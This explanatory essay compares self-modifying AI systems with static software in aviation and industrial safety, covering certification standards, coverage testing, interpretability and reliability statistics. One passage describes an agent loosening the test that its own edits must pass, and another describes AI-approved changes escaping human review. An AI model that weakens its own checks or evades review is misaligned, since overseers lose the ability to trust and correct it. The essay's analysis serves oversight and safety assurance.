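# Auditability and predictability of self-modifying AI compared with static software in high-reliability settings

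## What is a self-modifying AI system, and how does it differ from static software?

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own prompts, memory, tools, code or weights. Static software keeps the same instructions and parameters between releases, and people approve each release. The difference matters most in high-reliability settings, such as flight control or reactor protection, where failures must be very rare because they can kill people or cause great damage. Authorities approve software for these settings based on evidence about one fixed, documented version. If the system can change itself after approval, the version in use may differ from the one inspectors examined.

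Engineers correct and extend static software for as long as anyone uses it, but each change takes effect only after people approve a new release. They compare that release with a baseline, an identified and approved version against which they record every later change.

AI complicates the picture because an AI product has more than one kind of part. At its centre is a model, a very long list of numbers called weights that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. If the developers stop training and ship the result, they have a frozen model, whose weights no longer change in use. In a learning system the parameters go on changing in use. (Aviation regulators speak of "learned AI" and "learning AI".)

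A model is "frozen" when its weights are fixed. The harness around it consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn the model's outputs into actions. With a suitable harness, a model can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by running programs, searching and editing files. The harness can change as often as every hour while the weights stay fixed, and the system as a whole then modifies itself.

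### Auditability, predictability, readability and reliability

People often give one reason for preferring static software when they mean another, so it helps to distinguish four properties. Auditability is how well an outsider can establish what form a system had at a given time, why it had that form, and what it did. Predictability is how well someone who knows the system can predict its behaviour in a new case. Readability is how well a person can work out that behaviour by reading the system's code or other contents. Reliability is how consistently the system does what it should.

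A bedside monitor might run a one-line program that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate exceeds 180 beats a minute. Any nurse can read the rule and predict what the monitor will do at 150, and an investigator can later establish which rule was in force. But if the right limit for patients on a particular ward is 130, the monitor will miss every patient whose heart rate is between 130 and 180. It is unreliable, even though it is readable, predictable and auditable.

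Suppose the manufacturer replaces that line with a frozen neural network, trained on old recordings, that catches nearly all the dangerous cases. The system becomes more reliable, but nobody can tell from the network's several million weights what it will do with a particular heart trace. Staff can predict its error rate over a thousand similar patients, but not its output for the next one. An investigator with an archived copy can feed it the recording and reproduce the output, which establishes what the system was and what it did, but leaves mostly unexplained why it did it.

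Suppose instead that the manufacturer keeps the single limit but lets the monitor adjust it each night to suit the ward, using a short published formula and overwriting the old value. Anyone can read the formula, and the alarm may be very reliable, but after a patient dies, nobody can establish which limit applied that night. The monitor is hard to audit only because it keeps no record of past limits, and logging one number per night would fix that.

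### What can change, and whether a person can read the change

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves, places methods as different as self-training, saved skills and automated research in one framework. The framework covers what a system updates, what feedback guides the update, what carries over to later versions, and what control remains outside the system. An auditor would naturally start with what the system updates, because that largely determines whether a person can read the change.

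Memory is the easiest part to change. An agent writes notes to a file or database and loads them again in later tasks. The notes are usually plain text, so a person can read each one, given time. The prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task, are also plain text. But a reader can understand an instruction without knowing its effect. The consequences of adding a line such as "prefer the faster method" depend on how the model responds to it across thousands of tasks that the reader has not seen.

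Tools are programs that a model can call, such as a calculator, a search engine or a connection to a hospital's records. An agent may write a new tool as a script, which a programmer can read. It may also gain access to an existing tool, which takes only a one-line change in a settings file but has large consequences. If an outside company runs the tool, the company can change it without any change on the agent's side, and the auditor may have nothing to read.

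Harness code is ordinary program code that controls when to call the model, what to do with the answer and when to stop. Programmers can review changes to it almost as they would in conventional software, by reading a "diff", a line-by-line comparison of the old text with the new. But they cannot determine from this code what the model will return.

When an AI system's weights are updated, a computer can list exactly which numbers changed, but a person who reads the list learns almost nothing about what the system will now do differently. Developers therefore judge weight changes mainly by testing the new model.

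The last item is the procedure that makes the changes, which includes the training program, the instructions for editing, and the tests that determine whether an edit stays. Much of this is readable code or text. A change here deserves more attention than its length suggests, because it affects every later change. If an agent loosens the test that its own edits must pass, the edit may be only two lines long, but the reader must then distrust everything the test has let through since. Systems of this kind exist. The studies that Wen surveys show that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement, and Wen warns against mistaking repeated optimization for recursive self-improvement.

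The layers also affect one another. Wen lists interactions between updates among the field's central constraints, and these interactions also make review harder. A saved note that was harmless under last month's prompt may cause harm under this month's, and a reviewer who reads each change separately could approve both.

### Who proposes, who approves, and when

Two systems can change the same layer and still differ in everything an auditor cares about, so three further questions are needed.

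A person, a fixed mathematical rule, the system itself or another AI model may propose a change. A person, another model or an automatic gate may approve it, or nobody may. An automatic gate is a check that a proposed change must pass before it becomes permanent. Software projects usually handle changes through pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait until someone merges them into the shared code. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents in real projects that both open pull requests and perform code reviews.

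Systems also differ in whether they change during use or between releases. If a system changes between releases, people can take as long as they need to examine the new version while the approved one keeps running. If it changes during use, the version running at noon may differ from the one running at nine, and any review has to happen very quickly or after the new version has already acted.

The table places some familiar cases on this scheme, in their typical forms.

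| Case | What changes | Can a person read the change? | Who proposes it | Who approves it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine code that overwrites its own instructions | Program code in working memory | Yes, in the source code | The programmer, in advance | Whoever approved the program | In use |
| Adaptive controller | A few numerical settings | Yes | A fixed rule | Nobody individually; engineers approved the rule | In use |
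| Frozen image classifier | Weights, in a new release only | No | The developers | The developers, and a regulator where the law requires it | Between releases |
| Agent that saves new skills | Memory and tools | Yes, file by file | The agent | Often nobody, or an automatic gate | In use |
| Agent that rewrites its harness | Harness code, sometimes the change procedure | Yes, as a diff | The agent | Usually an automatic gate | In use or between runs |

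Self-modification predates AI. The SSEC, a computer that IBM demonstrated in January 1948, could alter its own instructions as if they were data. Programmers on IBM's later System/360 machines used the technique to open a file only once. They began a subroutine with a jump instruction set never to jump, so the first pass continued into the code that opened the file. During that pass, the program overwrote part of the instruction so that it would always jump, and every later pass skipped the opening step. The program modifies itself, but its author fixed in advance the only two forms it can take, and anyone reading the source can see both.

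Other programmers used self-modifying code to stop people from reading their programs. In the 1980s, some publishers protected their disks against copying with programs that were stored without a crucial instruction, the one that accessed the disk drive, and wrote it into memory after starting. Anyone who inspected the stored copy was therefore not examining the code that ran. Auditors of self-modifying AI face the same problem on a larger scale. The technique also has legitimate modern uses. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, rewrites parts of itself at start-up to suit the computer's processor.

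An adaptive controller changes itself often, but not deeply. If an aircraft responds sluggishly to its elevators, the controller raises its gain, the number that sets how large a movement it commands. This makes it a learning system. Engineers wrote the rule and can read every value it produces, but they don't approve the individual adjustments. A frozen image classifier, such as one that sorts X-rays, stays exactly as it was on the day of its release, but nobody can read how it works. People who want software they can understand would therefore prefer the controller, while those who want software that doesn't change would prefer the classifier.

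The agents differ from both because they write the content of the change themselves. An agent that saves skills finishes a task, records the method as short instructions or a script, and loads it when a similar task comes up. Nobody lists the possible skills in advance. An agent that rewrites its harness, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, goes further and edits the code that governs how it works. A person could read the changes that either kind of agent makes, but neither design guarantees that anyone will.

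### AI-written code and human review

AI now writes much of the code at the companies that build AI, but their software mostly does not modify itself. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated three quarters of new code at Google by April 2026, and human developers then reviewed it. The share had been 25% in October 2024. A program written this way is still static software, because a person approves the changes the model proposes and the product in use stays the same until the next release.

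Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, and that people remained involved even as some components became automated. The 88% figure measures steering and contributing, which are closer to proposing a change than to approving one. People may have reviewed some of the other 12%, and may have approved some of the 88% after only a brief look.

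OpenAI's agents also still leave much of the work to people, according to the company's figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI describes humans as "still central to AI development".

Practice looks looser outside the large laboratories. Of 268 merged pull requests by agents in Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index that tracks coding agents on the public code-sharing site GitHub, 54.5% had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and the index is still in development. The person who set the agent to work may also have read the code before merging it, without leaving a review on the site. Still, given this figure, it is unsafe to assume that a person has approved a change just because the project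 has an approval procedure.

That procedure is also under commercial pressure. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports that coding agents increased the amount of code developers wrote at more than 700 software firms, but not the amount of software the firms shipped. Slashdot filed the story under "human review bottleneck". A firm in that position has a reason to have a model do the reviewing as well.

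CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop in July 2025 that some observers see AI's part in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement. For an auditor, the distinction depends largely on how changes are approved. If a model drafts a change to the code that trains its successor, and an engineer reads and approves the draft before it takes effect, this is ordinary software development. If a second model approves the draft and no person reads it, the laboratory's models and tools together form a self-modifying system, even though each model in it is frozen.

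## Why do safety-critical industries prefer readable software that does not change by itself?

Nobody can test the software of an airliner or a reactor on every input it might meet. Engineers can break a sample of bolts to estimate how often the rest will fail, but Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) warn in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that such statistical methods do not apply to software. Developers in high-reliability settings therefore build an argument about one particular program. They set out what it must do, show that each part serves that purpose, check the parts, and make sure that the program in use is the one they checked. People can review a part only if they can read it, and the results of these checks hold only while the program stays the same.

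### From a hazard to an approved release

In aviation, the argument follows DO-178C, a standard that RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to meet the airworthiness rules, as set out in its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

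Thrust reversers are a simplified example. They redirect an airliner's engine thrust forwards to slow it after touchdown, and if they open in flight, the aircraft may crash. Engineers first list such hazards in a safety assessment, which is separate from DO-178C, and rate the worst outcome to which each piece of software could contribute. That rating sets the software's level, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to Level E, where DO-178C sets no objectives. The reverser software would probably be Level A.

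The assessment also shapes the requirements. In this case, the reversers may open only if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the left or the right main wheels carry weight. The software team turns this into more detailed requirements and then into source code, the text that programmers read. A program called a compiler translates the source code into the machine code that runs on the aircraft. At each step, reviewers check that the more detailed version complies with the one before it. At Levels A and B, someone other than the author must make many of these checks.

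The team also records traceability, which consists of two-way links between each requirement, the code that meets it and the test that checks it. An auditor can pick any line of code and follow the links to the reason for it. If a line has no link, either it is unnecessary or somebody forgot to write down a requirement. Sometimes the design adds a requirement, such as a short delay so that a bounce on landing does not open the reversers. Developers must report these additions to the safety assessors, who decide whether they create new hazards.

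Engineers then test the program against its requirements, with abnormal inputs as well as normal ones, and run tests on the type of computer the aircraft will use. They also need to be certain which version of the program produced the results. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstruct the reasoning implicit in DO-178C and show how much of that reasoning depends on configuration management, the practice of tracking versions. Developers label every item and establish baselines. They record problems so that no known fault is forgotten, and they review changes before accepting them. They archive each release in case an investigator needs it, and control which version goes onto which aircraft. They even control the compiler, because a different version might turn the same source code into slightly different machine code.

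DO-178C requires more testing and review at higher software levels, but all its configuration management objectives apply from Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. These objectives cover some documents less strictly at the lower levels. Even so, the developers of a minor system, who may check less of it, must know which version they have as reliably as the developers of a critical system.

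### What happens when somebody wants a change

Suppose the reversers sometimes open too late on wet runways, and the manufacturer decides that fast-spinning wheels should also count as proof of landing. The edit adds one condition to one line of code. Before making the edit, the manufacturer carries out a change impact analysis. According to the FAA, this analysis must establish how far the change extends, what it affects, and which checks the engineers need to do or repeat.

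The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists what to check when software changes, starting from the released baseline and including the software's level, development tools, processor, configuration data, interfaces, requirements, design and code. The analysis must also cover unedited parts that the change affects. In the example, the program now reads a wheel-speed sensor, so engineers have to ask what happens when that sensor fails and whether the anti-skid brakes read it at the same moment. Traceability makes this search manageable because its links lead from the edited line to everything connected with it.

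A manufacturer that does not change its software avoids most of this. If the program has a good service history and a high enough level, its original approval can also cover a new installation. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer static software, apart from safety.

The FAA also regulates how new software versions are loaded onto aircraft. Mechanics must be able to verify the part number of the software they load. The equipment must guard against corrupted or partial loading and prevent anyone from accidentally enabling the loading function during flight. DO-178C does recognise "user-modifiable" software, which an airline may change without returning to the regulator, but a person makes the change and must stay within limits set by the original approval.

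A program that rewrote its own reverser logic would bypass all of this. Its part number would still match the paperwork, but the trace links would point to code that no longer runs, and the test results would apply to an earlier version.

### The same idea in industrial plants

IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronics, such as the system that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. DO-178C sets objectives and largely lets developers choose how to meet them, while IEC 61508 also rates individual techniques. It recommends them more strongly as the level rises, according to Electronic Specifier.

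IEC 61508 also states the requirement for readable programs more explicitly. A draft of the first edition's part on software (IEC, 1997) requires that source code "be readable, understandable and testable". The design method must help both developers and others who need to understand the design. The software must also be "capable of being safely modified", which implies that people will change it and should be able to see what they are doing.

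The draft's rules on change resemble the aviation ones but are shorter. Source code documentation must include the configuration management history. If anyone changes the software during integration, an impact analysis must identify every affected module and the checks and redesign needed. Developers may also reuse older software if it has worked satisfactorily in a similar application, but this evidence depends heavily on how similar the new version and conditions are to the old ones.

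### How four tests can stand in for eight

Requirements-based tests can show that a program meets its requirements, but they easily miss code that no requirement calls for. Structural coverage analysis addresses this by measuring how much of the program the tests exercised. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, run them, and then look for code that the tests never reached. Such code may point to a missing test or a missing requirement, or it may not belong in the program.

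At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision (a point where the program chooses what to do next) come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

The reverser rule has three conditions. Call the pulled lever A, weight on the left wheels B, and weight on the right wheels C. The decision is "A and (B or C)". Each condition can be true or false, so there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

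| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on left wheels | C: weight on right wheels | Reversers open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | True | False | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 4 | False | False | True | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in B and have different outcomes, so B affects the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for C, and tests 3 and 4 for A. Level B's decision coverage is much weaker, because tests 2 and 3 alone would satisfy it. A program that ignored the lever and checked only the right wheels would pass both.

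Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally needs at least one more test than the number of conditions, while the number of possible combinations doubles with each condition added. In five airborne units from 1995, Hayhurst and colleagues found that about four fifths of the logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. For 36 independent inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests. Testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. NASA advises developers to simplify a requirement first, if they can, so that it no longer combines several conditions. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many aviation software developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

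MC/DC can also miss a serious mistake. Suppose a programmer forgets the brackets and writes "A and B or C". Most programming languages group the "and" first, so this means "(A and B) or C", and the reversers open whenever the right wheels carry weight, even if the pilot has not touched the lever. Test 4 exposes the fault. But a tester could instead have shown that A matters by comparing test 1 with a test in which the lever is not pulled and only the left wheels carry weight. With that test in place of test 4, the set still satisfies MC/DC, and the faulty program passes all four tests. Level A software therefore needs human review as well as tests, because a reviewer who reads the line beside its requirement has a good chance of noticing the missing brackets.

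### Coverage of a neural network

A neural network's program has hardly any branching decisions. It is mostly loops that multiply numbers by weights and add up the results, and it runs the same loops whether the camera shows a runway or a lake. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% structural coverage. That figure would be almost no use to an auditor, because what the network has learned is in its weights, not in the program's branches.

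In many networks, each neuron contains one simple decision: it adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Engineers could demand tests that switch every neuron on and off. But coverage in the aviation sense also involves comparing the code's behaviour with the requirement behind it, and no requirement specifies when a particular neuron should be on. Traceability is also harder because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, unreadable weights are hard to link directly to requirements.

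Configuration management still works for a frozen network, because its maker can label it, archive it and record which aircraft carries it. In Europe, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a change to the hardware or software that runs an approved network calls for an impact analysis, as it would for conventional software. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on frozen models, which engineers replace with newly trained ones if in-service data suggest an improvement. New aviation standards for machine learning are meant to supply other evidence in place of the missing traceability and coverage, but a system that kept learning in service would also lose the stable baseline that configuration management depends on.

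### Rules that keep a program analysable

Compilers for Ada, a programming language common in avionics, reject "A and B or C" unless it has brackets. This rule slightly limits the programmer's freedom but eliminates a whole class of mistakes. Gerard Holzmann applied the same principle more broadly in *The Power of 10* (2006), a set of ten coding rules he wrote at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that builds robotic spacecraft.

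Several of the rules let engineers calculate limits before the program runs. Every loop must have a fixed upper bound, so that an automatic checker can prove that it ends. No function, or named block of code, may call itself, directly or through others, so engineers can work out how deep the chain of calls can go. The program must reserve all its memory at start-up, so that an unlucky sequence of requests cannot make it run out halfway through a mission.

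Other rules make the code easier for people and analysis tools to follow. A function should fit on one printed page, about 60 lines, and variables should be visible only where the program needs them. Programmers must avoid jumps that obscure the order of execution, and limit the use of macros, which rewrite the source text before the compiler sees it. Holzmann restricts pointers, which refer to data by its location, and bans pointers to functions, because a tool often cannot tell which function such a pointer will call. The remaining rules help catch errors. Functions should contain an average of at least two assertions, which check that an expected condition holds. They must also check their inputs and the results that other functions return. The code must compile without warnings and pass static analysers, which are tools that examine a program without running it.

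An AI agent fits Holzmann's rules badly even if its weights never change, because its harness usually runs whichever tool the model selects. A programmer could write such a harness to follow the rules exactly as written and still defeat much of their purpose.

The FAA lists dynamic memory allocation and out-of-order execution among features that lead to unpredictable program behaviour. It does not ban them, but recommends that developers identify a remedy for each foreseeable source of error and specify the protection in the requirements. DO-178C calls for coding and design standards that exclude constructs with unverifiable outputs, and gives recursion (functions that call themselves) and dynamic objects as examples of what a project might exclude. Self-modifying code would be hard to reconcile with a rule against unverifiable outputs, because a static analyser examines only the stored program,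 before it modifies itself.

The technique tables in the 1998 and 2010 editions of IEC 61508 include dynamic reconfiguration, in which a running system reassigns its functions among its components, usually because one of them has failed. The tables make no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and mark it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. They give the same ratings to using AI to correct faults. A developer who wants to use either technique at SIL 2 or above has to justify it during safety planning and reach agreement with the assessor.

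*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) explains why the safety standard IEC 61508 has trouble even with neural networks that stay fixed. The standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings are hard to analyze, and the statistical alternatives remain controversial for safety. The paper also describes a case for letting a system change itself. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that kept adapting in flight, to keep the aircraft controllable if it lost some of its control surfaces. A static controller designed for an intact aircraft might have been no help then. But NASA ran these flights as experiments, with a pilot on board and very few people on the ground below.

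### Evidence that the standards work

Aviation software has a good safety record, but Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether the standards for such software "work", or even what that would mean. We cannot tell from the record which of the standards' objectives contributed to it. Backup systems, experienced engineers, or pilots who coped when the software failed may explain part of it.

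According to Holloway and Graydon, the developers of DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all its objectives were necessary but agreed much less about why. For many objectives, neither the standard nor its supporting documents give a reason. The standard aims for correctness, meaning that a program meets its requirements, but a correct program is safe only if a separate safety process has got the requirements right. Holloway and Graydon doubt whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

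Engineers may disagree about how much MC/DC contributes to safety, but the case for fixed, identified versions does not depend on that debate. No test result is much use if nobody knows which program produced it. The case for readability is weaker, because it assumes that people who can read a program will understand it.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a machine learning researcher at Duke University, defends readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to the common practice of keeping an unreadable model and adding a second, simpler one to explain its decisions. She argues that the explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because if it matched the original model in every case, it could replace that model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misleads people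 in the other 10%, and they cannot tell which cases those are.

Rudin argues that for data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, readable models are often nearly as accurate as black boxes. This weakens the usual defence of black boxes, which is that they are more accurate. Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted this about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that some US courts use. Rudin also argues that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple, which is a reason to expect similar results elsewhere.

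Her argument is strong where such a model exists and somebody has looked for it. It is weaker for images and sound, where a single pixel or sample means nothing by itself. Makers of automated vehicles use neural networks because, as Ladkin notes, these provide vision capabilities that automated driving needs.

A more basic objection is that people can read every part of a system without understanding the whole. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people in practice. Their experiments involved about 3,800 people, and in some of them participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants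 who could see the workings of a small model predicted its output better, but they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

Rudin can partly answer Lipton because she counts a model as interpretable only if it is simple enough for its users, and a model with a thousand rules would not be. The experiment is harder for her to answer because its model was small. It suggests that publishing a model's workings is no substitute for assigning someone to check them, though it does not show that trained reviewers with a written requirement would do as badly as volunteers guessing at prices.

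Conventional safety-critical software is too large to pass Rudin's test, and probably nobody understands all the code in a modern airliner. Under DO-178C, designers define the parts and their interfaces in advance, and each reviewer compares a small piece with its own requirement. An agent's edit to its memory or harness may be as short and clear as a line of Level A code, but unless somebody has defined the parts and interfaces beforehand, a reviewer has no requirement to compare the edit with and no list of what else it might affect.

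## How much safety evidence survives a change?

If a system has run unchanged for years without a serious failure, it is reasonable to infer that it is probably safe, and statisticians can quantify that inference. An operator may also cite this record when reviewers cannot tell what an edit might affect, but the record, like a test result, is evidence about the version that produced it.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if it concerns an identical system under identical conditions of use. They have some sympathy with the objection that this is too harsh. Small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability, so the old record is still relevant, but it is hard to work out how much weight to give it.

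### The 3/t rule

Software does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate because its inputs arrive unpredictably. If only a rare combination of inputs triggers a fault, the program will fail at irregular moments, much as a machine with a weak part does. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model software failures this way.

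Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). A long failure-free record is unlikely if the failure rate is high, so engineers can rule out every rate that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate satisfies e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after t failure-free hours is therefore about 3/t. For example, after a thousand failure-free hours, engineers can rule out only rates above about three failures per thousand hours.

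The rule holds only if the failure rate is constant, use during those hours resembles later use, and the system stays the same. Driving a car only in summer, for example, does not establish a bound on its failure rate on icy roads. A system that edits itself breaks the last condition, and its failure rate may change with each edit. Butler and Finelli consider changing rates in a footnote. Testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant rate.

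US and European aviation rules set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If t failure-free hours bound the failure rate at 3/t, showing that one unit meets this target would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. The target is not excessive, because a critical system that only just meets it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites this calculation.

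Manufacturers can spread the testing across many units, as long as they all run the same version. The table shows what manufacturers can establish by running a fleet of 1,000 units continuously without a failure.

| How often the fleet changes | Failure-free hours per version | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 1,000 | 1 in 330 hours |
| Every day | 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 hours |
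| Every week | 168,000 | 1 in 56,000 hours |
| Every year | 8.8 million | 1 in 2.9 million hours |
| Never, over 30 years | 263 million | 1 in 88 million hours |

The bound for weekly changes is about 1.8 in 100,000 per hour, roughly 18,000 times the aviation target. Even for the fleet that never changes, the bound is 11 times the target.

These figures also overstate the safety evidence for many self-modifying systems, because they apply only if all 1,000 units change in the same way at the same moment. If each unit edits its own memory to suit its work, after a week there are 1,000 versions with 168 hours each. Nobody can pool those hours, so the bound for any one unit is about one failure in 56 hours.

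### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure if they test one unit, and 114 years if they test 10,000. The wait falls to 16 days if a system receives only one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. But a flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testers can't save time this way.

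Engineers can also try to get credit for repairs by using reliability growth models, which fit a trend to a program's failures as bugs are removed and then extend it. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after engineers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If that improvement continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Developers who extrapolate from a self-improving agent's rising test scores have the same problem, and the agent's edits may not even be repairs.

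Littlewood and Strigini explain why fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so engineers remove them early, and the remaining ones are harder to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the possible harm from a bad repair is "unbounded". They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. They also report evidence that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off, after which another fix is as likely to make the software worse as better. If a system keeps editing itself beyond that point, each edit invalidates some of the safety evidence with no expected gain in reliability.

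A good history of past edits gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, and an assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini estimate its chance of succeeding next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 998 good edits, the estimated chance that the next is bad is still one in a thousand. They consider even this optimistic, because the next case may not resemble the earlier ones.

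*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to automated vehicles. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing reliably that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. Few single edits would improve safety by even 5%, so a developer cannot use road deaths to judge whether last week's edit helped. Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet matched the human crash rate. A developer with a large fleet can therefore check for common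 failures after each update, but not for the rare ones that matter most.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their basic message was still valid after two decades. Cheap computing now lets developers run very long tests in simulation, but these tests are only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that judges the results. Littlewood and Strigini also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate, which depends on the system and the available evidence.

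Static software has the same problem. Testing alone cannot show that a fixed flight control program meets the billion-hour target, so aviation regulators accept good development practice instead. But a fixed version keeps adding to its record in service, while a system that changes weekly has to start a new record each week. This matters less where people can tolerate one failure in 50,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 identical units can then change weekly and still gather enough evidence on each version, although only by the end of its week.

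### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides a program's operating record, engineers usually know how a team developed it and what the reviewers found. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this prior knowledge with the record. The textbook method requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can do honestly. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed a less demanding approach that became known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The calculation then considers every set of probabilities consistent with that statement and gives the most pessimistic result.

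Strigini (2025) used an invented example in a workshop talk to show why the remaining doubt matters. In it, 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10% have a one in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is one of the worse 10%. Safe flights gradually reduce this doubt, but an edit brings some of it back.

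Strong prior knowledge can save a lot of testing. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any driving, that an automated car's fatality rate is 100 times lower than the human rate. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), 69 million miles without a death then give 95% confidence that the car meets the human rate, where Kalra and Paddock needed 275 million. The driving only has to reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%. But the assessor needs good grounds for the initial 90%. These come from the development process for a conventional release, but have to be established again after each edit to a self-modifying system, perhaps with little more evidence than the system's own tests.

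Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini also suggest a weaker claim, in which an operator estimates how long the system is likely to keep running without an accident rather than proving a tiny failure rate. They call this period the confidence horizon. If an assessor is 92% sure that a design has no dangerous fault, any period of safe operation gives 95% confidence in another period five times as long. For example, two months without an accident in a pilot with a fixed number of vehicles would give 95% confidence that the next ten months will also be accident-free.

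This method uses a design's past operation to justify confidence in the future safety of that same design. A new version of a self-modifying system has no past operation, so on its first day the operator has only the prior belief. This is true even of a version that will last a week and therefore only has to be safe for a week.

### Carrying confidence from one version to the next

Salako and colleagues consider a change from version A to version B. Besides the usual prior beliefs, the assessor states how confident they are that B is no worse than A. In one example, the aim is 95% confidence that an automated car causes at most one death per 100 million miles, and the assessor starts out 90% sure that each version is 100 times better than that. Judged on its own, B would need to drive about 75 million miles without a death. If the assessor is also 95% confident that B is no worse than A,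 and A has driven 460 million miles without a death, B needs only about 17 million under their formula.

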